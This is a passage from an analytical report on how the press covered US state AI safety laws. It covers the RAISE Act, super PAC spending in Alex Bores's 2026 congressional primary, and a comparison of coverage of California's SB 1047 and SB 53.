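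Brockman backed the group personally, and OpenAI was not on the list of supporters. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) later reported that he and his wife had each given $12.5 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez distinguished Brockman from OpenAI, giving his title and noting that the company had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Gizmodo's *Move Over Crypto Bros, the AI PACs Are Here* also named him as an individual. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, did not name him, referring instead to "other AI heavyweights".

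Other reporters described the group's funders less carefully. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) called them venture capital firms and "AI companies", although Perplexity was the only AI developer on the launch list. The group had encouraged this by calling itself a coalition of leading AI companies. The Up and Up, a newsletter, credited "executives from OpenAI and Palantir". It correctly attributed the money to executives rather than their companies, but only one of them was from OpenAI. The clearest error came in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) named the individual donors correctly but then referred to "OpenAI and others behind Leading the Future".

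The most accurate short description would have been that OpenAI's president was funding a group whose aims largely matched the company's. According to a Wikipedia summary on the page for The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's Collin McCune before the group's launch. Lehane had written his letter to Newsom two weeks before the group went public. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

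### The announcement and Bores's reply

In *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, an article for The Nation, Bores later recalled learning of the attack by phone on 16 November. The super PAC had pledged to spend "millions" against him, and CNBC published the story the next day. Tech Brew credited Politico with the same news, so the super PAC was evidently announcing its target to more than one newsroom.

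The group accused Bores of advancing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" American AI companies. It also called the bill "uninformed", according to Gizmodo. Bores replied that he had a master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade of work in technology. He said the group was "telling on" itself if it was afraid of people "who understand their business regulating their business".

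This answered the charge of ignorance well, and Gizmodo and Common Dreams both used it. It did not address the other charge, because a legislator can understand AI well and still write a bill that holds companies back.

Bores then posted a link to his donation page on ActBlue, the Democrats' online fundraising service, and asked people to contribute if they didn't want "Trump megadonors writing all tech policy". Common Dreams said the post noted the super PAC's ties to Trump's supporters, and Gizmodo wrote that it was "not a bad pitch". Neither outlet named anyone who had donated to both Trump and the super PAC, or mentioned that the group had promised to help Democrats too. Bores was competing for Democratic votes, so he had a reason to make the dispute sound partisan.

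The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which published the parents' letter to Hochul a month later, also responded that day. It called Leading the Future a "Big Tech super PAC", although the super PAC's launch list included none of the largest technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project also exaggerated, as the parents' letter later did, by presenting the bill as protection against chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives".

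### How much readers learned about the bill

Common Dreams and Gizmodo both based their articles on CNBC's report. The Common Dreams article has ten paragraphs. One explains what the bill would require, another gives its status and Bores's description of it as "light-touch", and a third reports the group's objections. The other seven cover the super PAC, its backers, Bores's defiance, his appeal for money and the crowded primary.

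Gizmodo's shorter article is more evenly divided. Two of its six paragraphs are mostly about the bill, one examines the group's call for a national framework, and three are about money and tactics. Gizmodo wrote that the bill "still sits" on Hochul's desk, but the legislature had not yet delivered it to her.

*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), a Semafor opinion piece on the politics of AI, runs to about 25 paragraphs and describes the RAISE Act in a single clause. Weigel wrote that the bill "requires new AI safety standards, among other changes". It was not yet law, and like SB 53 it left companies to write their own safety plans.

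| Article | Space given to the bill | Mentions the ban on releasing dangerous models | Evidence that the attack helped Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams | Two of ten paragraphs | No | None claimed |
| Gizmodo | Two of six paragraphs | Yes | His reply and his appeal for donations |
| Weigel | One clause in about 25 paragraphs | No | No figures |
| Tech Brew | Three of ten questions, and part of the introduction | Yes | None claimed |

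Common Dreams and Weigel plainly used the strategy frame, and their headlines and openings had some of its combative language. Common Dreams wrote that the super PAC had chosen a target "for destruction", and Gizmodo's headline said the AI industry was "here to buy the next election". TechCrunch's headline included "He says bring it on", which cast Bores as a fighter accepting a challenge.

The frame suited this story better than it would have suited one about a bill's passage. A group with $100 million had promised to spend part of it defeating a legislator over one bill, and readers needed to know who was paying. But to judge whether the attack was reasonable, they also needed to know what the bill did, and Common Dreams left out its most contested provision, the ban on releasing dangerous models. If the bill had only required companies to publish plans and report incidents, the claim that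 it would "handcuff" them would have sounded absurd. The ban gave the claim some basis. Gizmodo mentioned the ban but called the bill "not exactly burdensome" without considering whether a company might reasonably fear it.

Tech Brew's article differed from the others, partly because its reporter happened to have interviewed Bores before the announcement. The questions were therefore mostly about legislation, his technical background and federal policy, and only two of the ten were about the congressional race. The article mentions the super PAC in one sentence of its introduction.

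That interview told readers much more about how Bores had written the bill. He said he had sent all the major developers a first draft in August 2024 and another in December, and had received edits on both. After publishing the bill in March 2025, he amended it in May and June. He also explained chapter amendments and said he expected formal talks about changing the bill to begin soon. Anyone who read this in November would have been far better prepared for Hochul's rewrite than someone who had read only about the super PAC.

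Bores told Tech Brew that the bill was regulation as light as telling companies "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it." The interviewer did not ask him about the bill's release ban, which goes well beyond that, though the article's introduction had mentioned it.

### Claims about China and a national framework

Leading the Future argued that laws like the RAISE Act would weaken the United States against China and that regulation should come from the federal government. Reporters could have tested both arguments.

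Reporters mostly quoted the super PAC's claim that AI regulation would hurt the United States without testing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported McCune's warning that bad policy would put America's "economic strength and national security" at risk, and countered it only by noting that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had warned about powerful AI. Their warnings concern a different danger and do not show whether a disclosure rule would slow American companies. Weigel let Vlasto ask whether readers would rather have the United States or China control the technology, but did not ask him for an example of a model that the RAISE Act would have delayed or an estimate of what compliance would cost.

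The June bill would have covered some Chinese developers too. Although New York might have struggled to enforce it against a company in China, a bill that imposed the same duties on Chinese companies was a poor example of a law that favoured them, and none of these articles pointed this out.

The argument for a national framework got more scrutiny. Gizmodo agreed that a single framework would be desirable, but pointed out that none existed and asked whether the demand for one was "just an excuse" to stop states from acting. It added that "no framework is a consistent one". This was the sharpest challenge to the group in the early coverage. Gizmodo also claimed, without giving a source, that the Trump administration did not want a national framework.

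Tech Brew put the patchwork argument to Bores, who accepted part of it. He said a federal law would be the best solution for many aspects of AI, and that 50 different sets of rules lasting forever would be "not good". But he argued that states could act and correct their mistakes faster, noting that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

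His answer shows that the two sides disagreed less about the goal than the articles about the super PAC suggested. Both wanted federal rules eventually, but they disagreed about how demanding those rules should be and whether states should act in the meantime.

Weigel reported another accusation, that Bores was a "catspaw" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. Bores answered that the super PAC was "searching for a boogeyman". Weigel did not report who had donated to Bores or helped draft the bill, which would have helped readers judge the accusation.

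### The first stories that the attack had backfired

The Tech Oversight Project claimed on the first day that the attack would strengthen Bores's reputation. Gizmodo wrote that the super PAC "seems to have lit a fire" under him, citing his reply and his request for donations. On 26 November, nine days after the announcement, Weigel wrote that the super PAC had picked its first target "and missed", and that the attention had been "a nice boost" for the campaign. WIRED's headline more cautiously attributed the judgment to Bores, with the words "He Thinks It Backfired".

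The attack drew national attention to Bores. He was one of at least nine Democrats in the race, and Weigel noted that he had not been close to being a frontrunner. The Up and Up covered him because he had "made headlines" as the super PAC's first target. National publications don't usually interview a state legislator in a crowded primary seven months before the vote.

There was little evidence that the attack benefited Bores further. Gizmodo and Common Dreams reported that Bores had asked for money but not how much he received. Weigel gave no donation figures either. Bores had already raised $1.2 million in October, so even a large total would have been weak evidence without comparing donations from the weeks before and after the attack.

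None of them cited a poll of the district. Weigel's only figures came from a national survey for the public relations firm Edelman, in which 17 percent of Americans wanted greater use of AI in everyday life. This suggests that an AI super PAC might be an unpopular opponent, but it isn't evidence that voters in Manhattan had noticed this one. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning the nomination stayed at around 10 percent in the days after the announcement, about where it had been since early November. People had bet only about $48,000 in total, so the price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that Bores got a large boost.

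Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack. Calvin sided with Bores on AI regulation. Even if his figure was right, a candidate can rise from single digits for many reasons over seven months, including his own campaigning.

In November, the evidence that the attack had backfired was mostly Bores's word and the attention reporters were giving him. Bores had good reason to say it had backfired, since donors are more likely to give to a candidate who seems to be gaining from an attack. Weigel's use of "missed" was also premature, because the group had barely begun its campaign. According to Bores, the group raised its pledge to at least $10 million about three weeks after the announcement. Weigel used Semafor's section for disagreement to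 describe the group's new issue advertisements, and nobody in the article argued that the attack might still work.

Reporters who described the attack as backfiring also judged it only by its effect on Bores. Bores wrote in The Nation that the group's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him and so deter other politicians. If so, the publicity could have helped both sides, by winning Bores supporters and by warning legislators elsewhere that they might be attacked over a similar bill. Lapowsky's anonymous source, who suspected in December that the super PAC had scared Hochul, was describing this kind of deterrence.

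By the end of the year, the dispute had grown beyond Bores. CNN, in a report carried by the local California broadcaster KION, described the group's first candidate advertisements, in New York and Texas, as part of a seven-figure campaign. It also reported that former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, were forming a rival network called Public First.

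## How the 2026 advertisements and Bores's defeat were reported

The best-known advertisement against Bores began running in January 2026 and attacked him over his past job at the data company Palantir rather than his AI bill. An affiliate of Leading the Future paid for it, and reporters quickly noticed that one of the group's backers had co-founded Palantir. Other groups eventually spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. He still lost the Democratic primary on 23 June by about four percentage points to a fellow assemblymember who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. By then many reporters were describing the race as a war between OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was not a named donor and Anthropic had barred the use of its money in elections.

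### The attack on his work at Palantir

Leading the Future enters Democratic races through a super PAC called Think Big. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Think Big spent nearly $120,000 in December on a first advertisement against Bores and then $326,000 on a second. In the second, it accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE" (US Immigration and Customs Enforcement). In the CNN story *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Wright quoted the narrator: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

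Bores sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations. He said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. However, he had worked at Palantir while it held the ICE contract, and the controversy over that contract began well before he left. City & State examined this history in *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026).

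City & State therefore gave readers reason to doubt both sides. The magazine reported that Bores had worked for a company with an ICE contract, but no evidence that he had built ICE's tools. However, the dates did not fully fit his account of quitting on principle. Wright included Bores's statement that he had quit over the contract but left out his denial that he had worked on it, which was the point in dispute.

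Wright focused more on who had paid. He called it a "twist" that a group launched with help from Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was condemning Bores for having worked at Palantir. CNN later corrected the story to say that current Palantir executives were not among Leading the Future's donors. When City & State asked about Lonsdale, the group's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, and not to Think Big.

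City & State called this a technical distinction. Transformer's *Think Big*, part of a tracker compiled from federal filings, supports Vlasto on direct gifts. It lists two top donors: Leading the Future, with $24.5 million, and the investor Ron Conway, with $500,000. But Leading the Future, the parent group that provided nearly all of Think Big's money, had named Lonsdale as a supporter at its launch, so the charge of hypocrisy still had some merit. Some of Bores's supporters overstated the charge. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a "PAC sponsored by Palantir", a claim that none of these reports support.

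### Why the advertisement left out AI

The passages that City & State and Wright quoted from the Palantir advertisement did not mention AI regulation, although that was why Leading the Future had entered the race. Vlasto defended the advertisement by accusing Bores of hypocrisy, saying that he "postures for political gain" and that the public was entitled to know everything he had done at Palantir. In the same statement, he also said Bores was handing AI oversight to "Albany bureaucrats" to please "doomer supporters", meaning people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Neither article includes an explanation from Vlasto of why the advertisement made a different case to voters than he made to reporters.

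The forum post suggested that the group avoids the subject because its position is "wildly unpopular". Polling gives this explanation some support. Wright and NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* both cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans favoured AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The rival advertisements also fit the explanation, as News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) reported that a group supporting Bores advertised his bill as the reason to elect him.

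But Think Big may have considered ICE the stronger subject. City & State expected the race to depend on how candidates would fight Trump. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported for Fortune that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that voters ranked AI 29th among 39 issues. A consultant would choose the same advertisement whether the position was unpopular or the issue was minor, so the advertisement's content can't show which explanation is right.

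An Associated Press report that Newsday carried in June suggests a further possibility. Leading the Future had opposed the original RAISE Act but "acceded to a modified version" that Hochul negotiated. Having accepted the law, the group had less reason to campaign against it, though it still called Bores's views extreme. Most reporters left this out, and their readers would have assumed that the group was still fighting the act.

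Some of the group's advertisements also mentioned AI. NOTUS described the December advertisement as targeting Bores "over his pro-AI regulation stances". A later one attacked him for support he had received in 2022 from a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. According to News Times, it included the question "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The question presupposes that someone should shape AI safety, and voters could not tell from it that the sponsor wanted fewer state rules.

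### What each side spent

A week before the vote, Bores wrote in his essay for The Nation that Leading the Future "is spending $10 million" against him. The essay is campaign advocacy. The $10 million was the amount he said the group had pledged, and the group's reported spending never reached it.

Super PACs must report large expenditures to the Federal Election Commission within a day or two. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), dated 14 February, listed $1,217,294 spent against Bores since 1 January, including a direct mailing. Five days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) put the figure at $1.1 million. With the December advertisement, the filing's total rises to about $1.34 million. Two accurate stories that week could have differed by more than $200,000, depending on which filing the reporter used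 and whether they counted December.

Money for Bores arrived later. Bloomberg Law reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC linked to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, was spending $450,000 on him. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the super PAC had spent only slightly more than that by the first-quarter filings. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) recorded new payments by Think Big against him in March. An undated page of the tracker, evidently from later in the spring, shows $4.17 million against Bores and $5.5 million for him, so his supporters had overtaken his opponents in spending by then. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* put the final sums at more than $8 million against him and more than $19 million for him.

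| Date | Against Bores, from filings | Against Bores, in the press | For Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–19 February | Think Big: $1.22 million since 1 January | Bloomberg Law: $1.1 million | Bloomberg Law: $450,000 |
| Late March to mid-April | Transformer: at least $420,000 more, on 16 and 27 March | – | Axios: nearly $470,000 |
| 10–17 June | Think Big: $6.47 million since 1 January | Newsday: $7.6 million | Newsday: more than $10 million |
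| After the primary | Transformer: $8.16 million in all | Rogelberg: $8 million | Transformer: more than $19 million |

The press figures for spending against Bores are credible. The June figures differ by about $1.1 million, but the Associated Press published a week after the filing, near the end of the campaign, and the final total makes its number plausible. Its figures for spending in support of Bores are harder to follow. The report first said that groups "partly funded by Anthropic" had spent more than $10 million, then that Public First had spent more than $6 million through a subsidiary. It did not say who had spent the rest.

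### Whether Anthropic paid for the support

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and it passes money to three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Reporters often left out the nonprofit and linked the super PACs directly to Anthropic. In a story about a North Carolina primary that month, The American Prospect (2026) called Jobs and Democracy PAC "Anthropic's super PAC". Bloomberg Law described it as "backed by Anthropic".

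In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, that the company had barred its donation to Public First Action from being used to influence federal elections. Bloomberg, The Washington Post and many others had assumed that the money would pay for campaign spending, and Transformer admitted that it had too. The article said this assumption was wrong, or at least much too simple. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected it. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that stops government contractors from making political contributions.

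Transformer suggested that the confusion had helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors thought it had more money to oppose Leading the Future than it did. This inference is reasonable, but the article gave no example of a politician or donor whom the reports had swayed.

The restriction also matters less than it first appears. A nonprofit of this kind may engage in politics as long as that is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Anthropic's donations for public education therefore increase how much the nonprofit can spend on elections from its other donations. Some of those other donations reached the race. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in a single reporting period. Transformer's *AI safety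 PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly disclosed donor. So the largest source of support for Bores, who campaigned against secretive companies, drew heavily on donors whom voters could not identify.

Some reporters became more careful after April. In June, Transformer wrote that Anthropic funded the network "indirectly". Others did not, and Rogelberg opened her post-primary story by saying two AI companies "had just spent $27 million" on the seat. That sum included $3.3 million from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, a group backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. OpenAI's link to the spending on the other side was its president's personal donations. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action on 21 July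 and this time stated publicly that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

### Rival companies, rival principles or one candidate

At the start of the year, NOTUS presented the race as an industry's attempt to buy a friendlier Congress, opposed by a sceptical public and "wealthy pro-regulation donors", and did not mention Anthropic. It named Lonsdale, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman as both major donors to Trump and backers of Leading the Future, which was evidence for a link that Bores had asserted in November.

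After Anthropic's donation, reporters wrote more often about the rivalry between companies. Bloomberg Law called the district "the first battleground for rival AI companies". The Associated Press covered the same rivalry in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), and NPR used the phrase "proxy war" in a story that Michigan Public published as *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

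Treating the race as a commercial quarrel suited Leading the Future and the other candidates, because voters could then ignore the law that had started it. Vlasto claimed that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" had set out to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Brad Carson, who runs Public First, objected that "two philosophical movements" were fighting, and Bores said much the same. The Associated Press report quoted all four men, which makes it one of the fairest accounts of the dispute, even with "family feud" in its headline.

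There is evidence for both readings. Larsen had invested in Anthropic, as the Associated Press disclosed. But the Transformer tracker also recorded 21 contributions to Bores from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, along with $73,800 from people at Google and $186,000 from people at Anthropic. The OpenAI donors were not taking their employer's side in a proxy war. The tracker's labels for the two camps, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", are also a problem, because Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation if Congress writes it, and Bores had told NOTUS that regulation need not slow innovation.

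Bores's essay in The Nation, published in the final week of the campaign, told a simpler story about one candidate and the billionaires trying to destroy him. He wrote that "the only answer to organized money is organized people", but did not mention the groups that had by then spent more than $10 million on his behalf. The headline of The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* also mentioned only the effort to "tank" him, but the article gave both sides' totals directly underneath. It explained the RAISE Act in more detail than most coverage of the race, including the law's 72-hour deadline and fines.

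Some reporters portrayed Bores as a lone underdog. As a description of the spending, this was roughly accurate in February, when Think Big had spent more than twice as much as his supporters, but it was out of date by June.

### How reporters explained the result

Lasher led Bores 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the votes counted, according to Associated Press figures in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Transformer reported the same gap with 87 percent counted. An independent poll in April had put Bores nine points behind. Polls in May showed the two men within four points of each other, and some had Bores ahead.

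Of eight outlets that covered the outcome, none credited Leading the Future with the victory in its headline. NOTUS came closest to crediting the group, describing the result well down its article *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* as one of the group's "first electoral victories in a competitive election". Strictly, this means only that the group's side won. But NOTUS did not mention that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and without that fact the result looks like a defeat for AI regulation.

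Axios did report the co-sponsorship and Lasher's support for a moratorium on building data centres. It concluded that the race was not "a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results". Carson had made a similar point before the vote, telling the Associated Press of Lasher, "We win either way," although his organization had spent about $13 million trying to elect Bores.

Axios was sensibly cautious, but its evidence was thin. It relied heavily on Bores's ally Nathan Calvin, who said that the backlash against the super PAC Leading the Future had lifted Bores to "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin also took the group's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. It could have had other reasons, such as not wanting to provoke Lasher, who was almost certain to enter Congress. Axios also inferred from that week's primaries that challenging the industry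 was not "politically toxic", although the best-known challenger had just lost.

According to the headline on Rogelberg's story, the winner, Lasher, had told both companies "to get lost". He actually said in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg also wrote that he had pledged to pursue "the same AI regulation agenda" as Bores, which goes beyond the speech she quoted. Transformer's comparison shows that the two men's agendas differed. Bores wanted independent safety testing of frontier models and plans for a possible kill switch, while Lasher's proposals covered data centres, government surveillance and wage insurance.

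Rogelberg also never mentioned the RAISE Act, the New York law that had made Bores a target, though she mentioned California's SB 1047. Her only outside source was Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had opposed SB 53. She identified the group but did not mention its lobbying on the subject.

| Report | Emphasis in the headline | Reading of the AI money | Says Lasher backed the RAISE Act | Mentions $10 million for Lasher |
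|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | Nadler's chosen successor | A win for Leading the Future | No | Yes |
| Axios | Resistance to AI money | No simple effect | Yes | No |
| Transformer | Lessons for AI politics | Effect hard to isolate | No | Yes |
| Rogelberg | A proxy war that both companies lost | Little return for either side | No | Yes |

The Verge also treated the two sides as equals in *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), whose headline called the race a draw. Local coverage gave AI less prominence. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) put the AI money in a subheading and opened with an "establishment-backed" candidate rising above a crowded field. A week later, the paper described a contest between the unions backing Bores and Lasher's party allies. OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026),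 an NPR story, listed tech money as one of several takeaways. These accounts were probably closer to how many voters saw their choice.

### Why one race cannot show what the money did

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had worked for Hochul. Both endorsed him. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Because of these advantages, the effect of the AI money on the result can't be isolated.

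The changes over time also have several possible explanations. Transformer reported that Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent in November to 31 percent on the day before the vote. That fits the claim that the attack raised his profile, but Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 percent to 68, so bettors had mostly given up on the other candidates. The polls narrowed between April and May, as spending grew on both sides. The cause could have been supportive advertisements, a backlash against the hostile ones, or voters starting to pay attention to a crowded race.

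A person interviewed in the NPR story called the campaign "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway elections. But Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, so there was no other such race to compare with his. In its other races, the group supported candidates, many of them incumbents, who usually win anyway.

The attack also seems to have attracted money to the cause it opposed. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had received $20 million in the ten days before 30 June, and that organizers credited a backlash against super PAC spending. The organizers had an interest in saying so, and donors might have given anyway during a prominent primary.

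None of this measures the effect on other politicians, which several observers thought was the main purpose of the advertisements. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal". The NPR interviewee expected the winning side to publicise its victory, but Leading the Future issued only a general statement in favour of national rules with "strong and smart guardrails". Axios found one legislator, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who had not backed down after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He won his own race that week. Reporters can find politicians like him more easily than legislators who quietly decide against sponsoring an AI bill.

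## Was the coverage calmer than that of SB 1047?

Reporters used milder language about SB 53 than they had about SB 1047 a year earlier, and they placed its opponents much lower in their stories. It is harder to show that coverage became less polarized. The fight over SB 1047 had been within the Democratic Party and within the technology industry rather than between the two parties, so the 2024 coverage already had little partisan division.

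No published study appears to compare news coverage of SB 1047 with coverage of the 2025 laws, but there is research on AI news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares news narratives across world regions, found that North American coverage emphasizes caution more than innovation or collaboration. This emphasis was closely tied to a general negativity in North American news, so it may reflect journalistic habit more than anything about AI. The study also cites earlier work that found AI coverage growing more negative. If that trend continued into 2025, the milder stories about SB 53 were an exception, though stories about bills are a small part of AI news.

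Researchers often measure tone with sentiment analysis, in which software scores text as positive or negative. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) warns that such studies often use black-box methods whose results are hard to interpret. The software could also score a calm article about SB 53 as negative, because even a calm article has to mention bioweapons and mass deaths. Reading matched articles side by side avoids this problem but is practical only for a small sample.

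### Four pairs of articles

The Associated Press, KQED, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune each reported both the 2024 veto and the 2025 signature. ABC News ran the Associated Press story on the veto as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. KQED published its own report, *California Blinks*, and Fortune covered the decision in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

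In the table, "opening" means the first two paragraphs. The opponents' column leaves out Newsom, who vetoed one bill and signed the other.

| Article | Conflict wording in headline and opening | First opponent of the bill | Quoted in favour | Quoted against | Division reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2024 | "Major blow" | Paragraph 4 of 24 | Wiener, a former OpenAI researcher | Nancy Pelosi | House Democrats against a Democrat's bill |
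| Associated Press, 2025 | None about the bill | Paragraph 8 of 15 | Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic | None | Some tech companies against the law; Republicans against state rules |
| KQED, 2024 | "Blinks", "11th hour" | Paragraph 5 of 18 | Wiener, Anthropic, the AI critic Gary Marcus | Representative Zoe Lofgren | Industry insiders on both sides |
| KQED, 2025 | None | Paragraph 12 of 13 | Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic, Meta, Encode, a coalition of advocacy groups | Silicon Valley Leadership Group | AI developers for, business groups against |
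| Los Angeles Times, 2024 | "Opposed by Silicon Valley" | Headline | Wiener, a letter from Hollywood figures | Chamber of Progress | Silicon Valley and Democrats |
| Gutierrez, 2025 | Only Newsom's phrase "submitting to industry" | Paragraph 10 of 11 | Newsom, Wiener | Chamber of Progress | Trade groups against |
| Brice, 2024 | "Controversial", "innovation killer", "fierce debate" | Headline | Wiener, Elon Musk | None | The "tech community" |
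| Nolan, 2025 | "Forcing" | Paragraph 10 of 13 | Newsom, Encode, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Secure AI Project, Miles Brundage | Andreessen Horowitz | Industry "divided" |

The wording became milder in all four pairs. Much of the strong language in 2024 was the reporters' own. The Associated Press wrote of "fierce opposition", KQED wrote of a "pitched battle", and the Los Angeles Times called the bill "fiercely debated". KQED's liveliest language in 2025 was about SB 1047, which it called "target No. 1 for Silicon Valley lobbyists" and said had "spooked" prominent politicians.

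Reporters quoted opponents about as often in 2025 as in 2024, but less prominently. In each year, three of the four articles quoted an opponent of the bill other than Newsom. The Associated Press quoted only three words from former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi in 2024 ("kill California tech"), and Brice paraphrased the bill's critics without quoting any except Newsom. All four newsrooms introduced opponents in the headline or the first third of the text in 2024, but none introduced them before the halfway point in 2025.

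Some of the change comes from comparing coverage of a veto with coverage of a signature. Reporters covering the 2024 veto had to explain why Newsom rejected the bill, and his reasons overlapped with the opponents' arguments, while reporters covering the signature had to explain what the new law required. But "pitched battle" and "fierce opposition" describe the months before the veto, so this difference explains those phrases less well. A fairer test would compare stories from the weeks when each bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

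KQED's veto story also gave much more attention to political motives. It discussed Newsom's presidential ambitions, and KQED asked the political scientist Thad Kousser how the governor might weigh the judgment of history. Marcus told KQED that few US politicians seemed willing to challenge the biggest technology companies. The signing-day stories on SB 53 left such motives out.

Other coverage of the veto resembles these four articles. Shepardson and Tong (2024), in *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill*, called SB 1047 "hotly contested" in their first sentence for Reuters. An NPR story, published by MPR News as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024), mentioned the division in its headline. Axios provides the clearest contrast. Its 2024 headline, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, called SB 1047 "controversial", while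 its headline a year later called SB 53 "major".

The New York Times is an exception, because it used stronger conflict language when covering the milder bill. *California Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Safety Bill* (Isenberg, 2024), a digest of the newspaper's story, did not describe a fight. It called SB 1047 a proposal "aimed at curtailing the growth of the new technology", which is a slanted description of a bill about safety tests and liability, though the digest may have reworded the original. In 2025 the newspaper wrote of the industry's "war" against state regulation.

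### The RAISE Act as a third case

Coverage of New York's bill suggests that strict bills don't lead to heated coverage by themselves. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 contained much the same ban on releasing dangerous models as SB 1047, yet the first reports were dry. The language grew sharper in the autumn, when reporters turned to the lobbying campaign, and again in December, when they described Hochul's rewrite with words such as "watered down" and "defanged".

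Stories about Alex Bores's congressional race were more combative. Reporters wrote of a candidate marked "for destruction", a "proxy war" and a "family feud". These stories were mostly about money and rival companies, and several hardly described the law. Counting them together with stories about the bill would make coverage of the RAISE Act look at least as heated as that of SB 1047.

Hochul's signing of the RAISE Act is a better comparison for Newsom's signing of SB 53 than his veto of SB 1047 is, since both governors signed a bill. But some reporters presented her signing as defiance of Trump, who had issued an executive order eight days earlier. Reporters had no such recent federal action to write about when Newsom signed SB 53.

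### Outlets, parties and votes

Outlets with different political leanings covered SB 1047 in much the same way. AllSides (2024), which rates the political bias of news organizations, listed one veto story as coming from a left-leaning outlet. That story reported that the bill had divided the AI industry and drawn criticism from prominent Democrats. Fox News, whose audience is largely conservative, wrote that the bill had faced "staunch opposition" from start-ups, large companies and several Democratic lawmakers, and described the veto as a major setback for attempts to create guardrails.

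Fox News took that description from the Associated Press. KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* also used the agency's text, with a few added comments from Wiener. When outlets share wire copy, their coverage looks uniform, and a list of outlets overstates how many reporters examined the bill.

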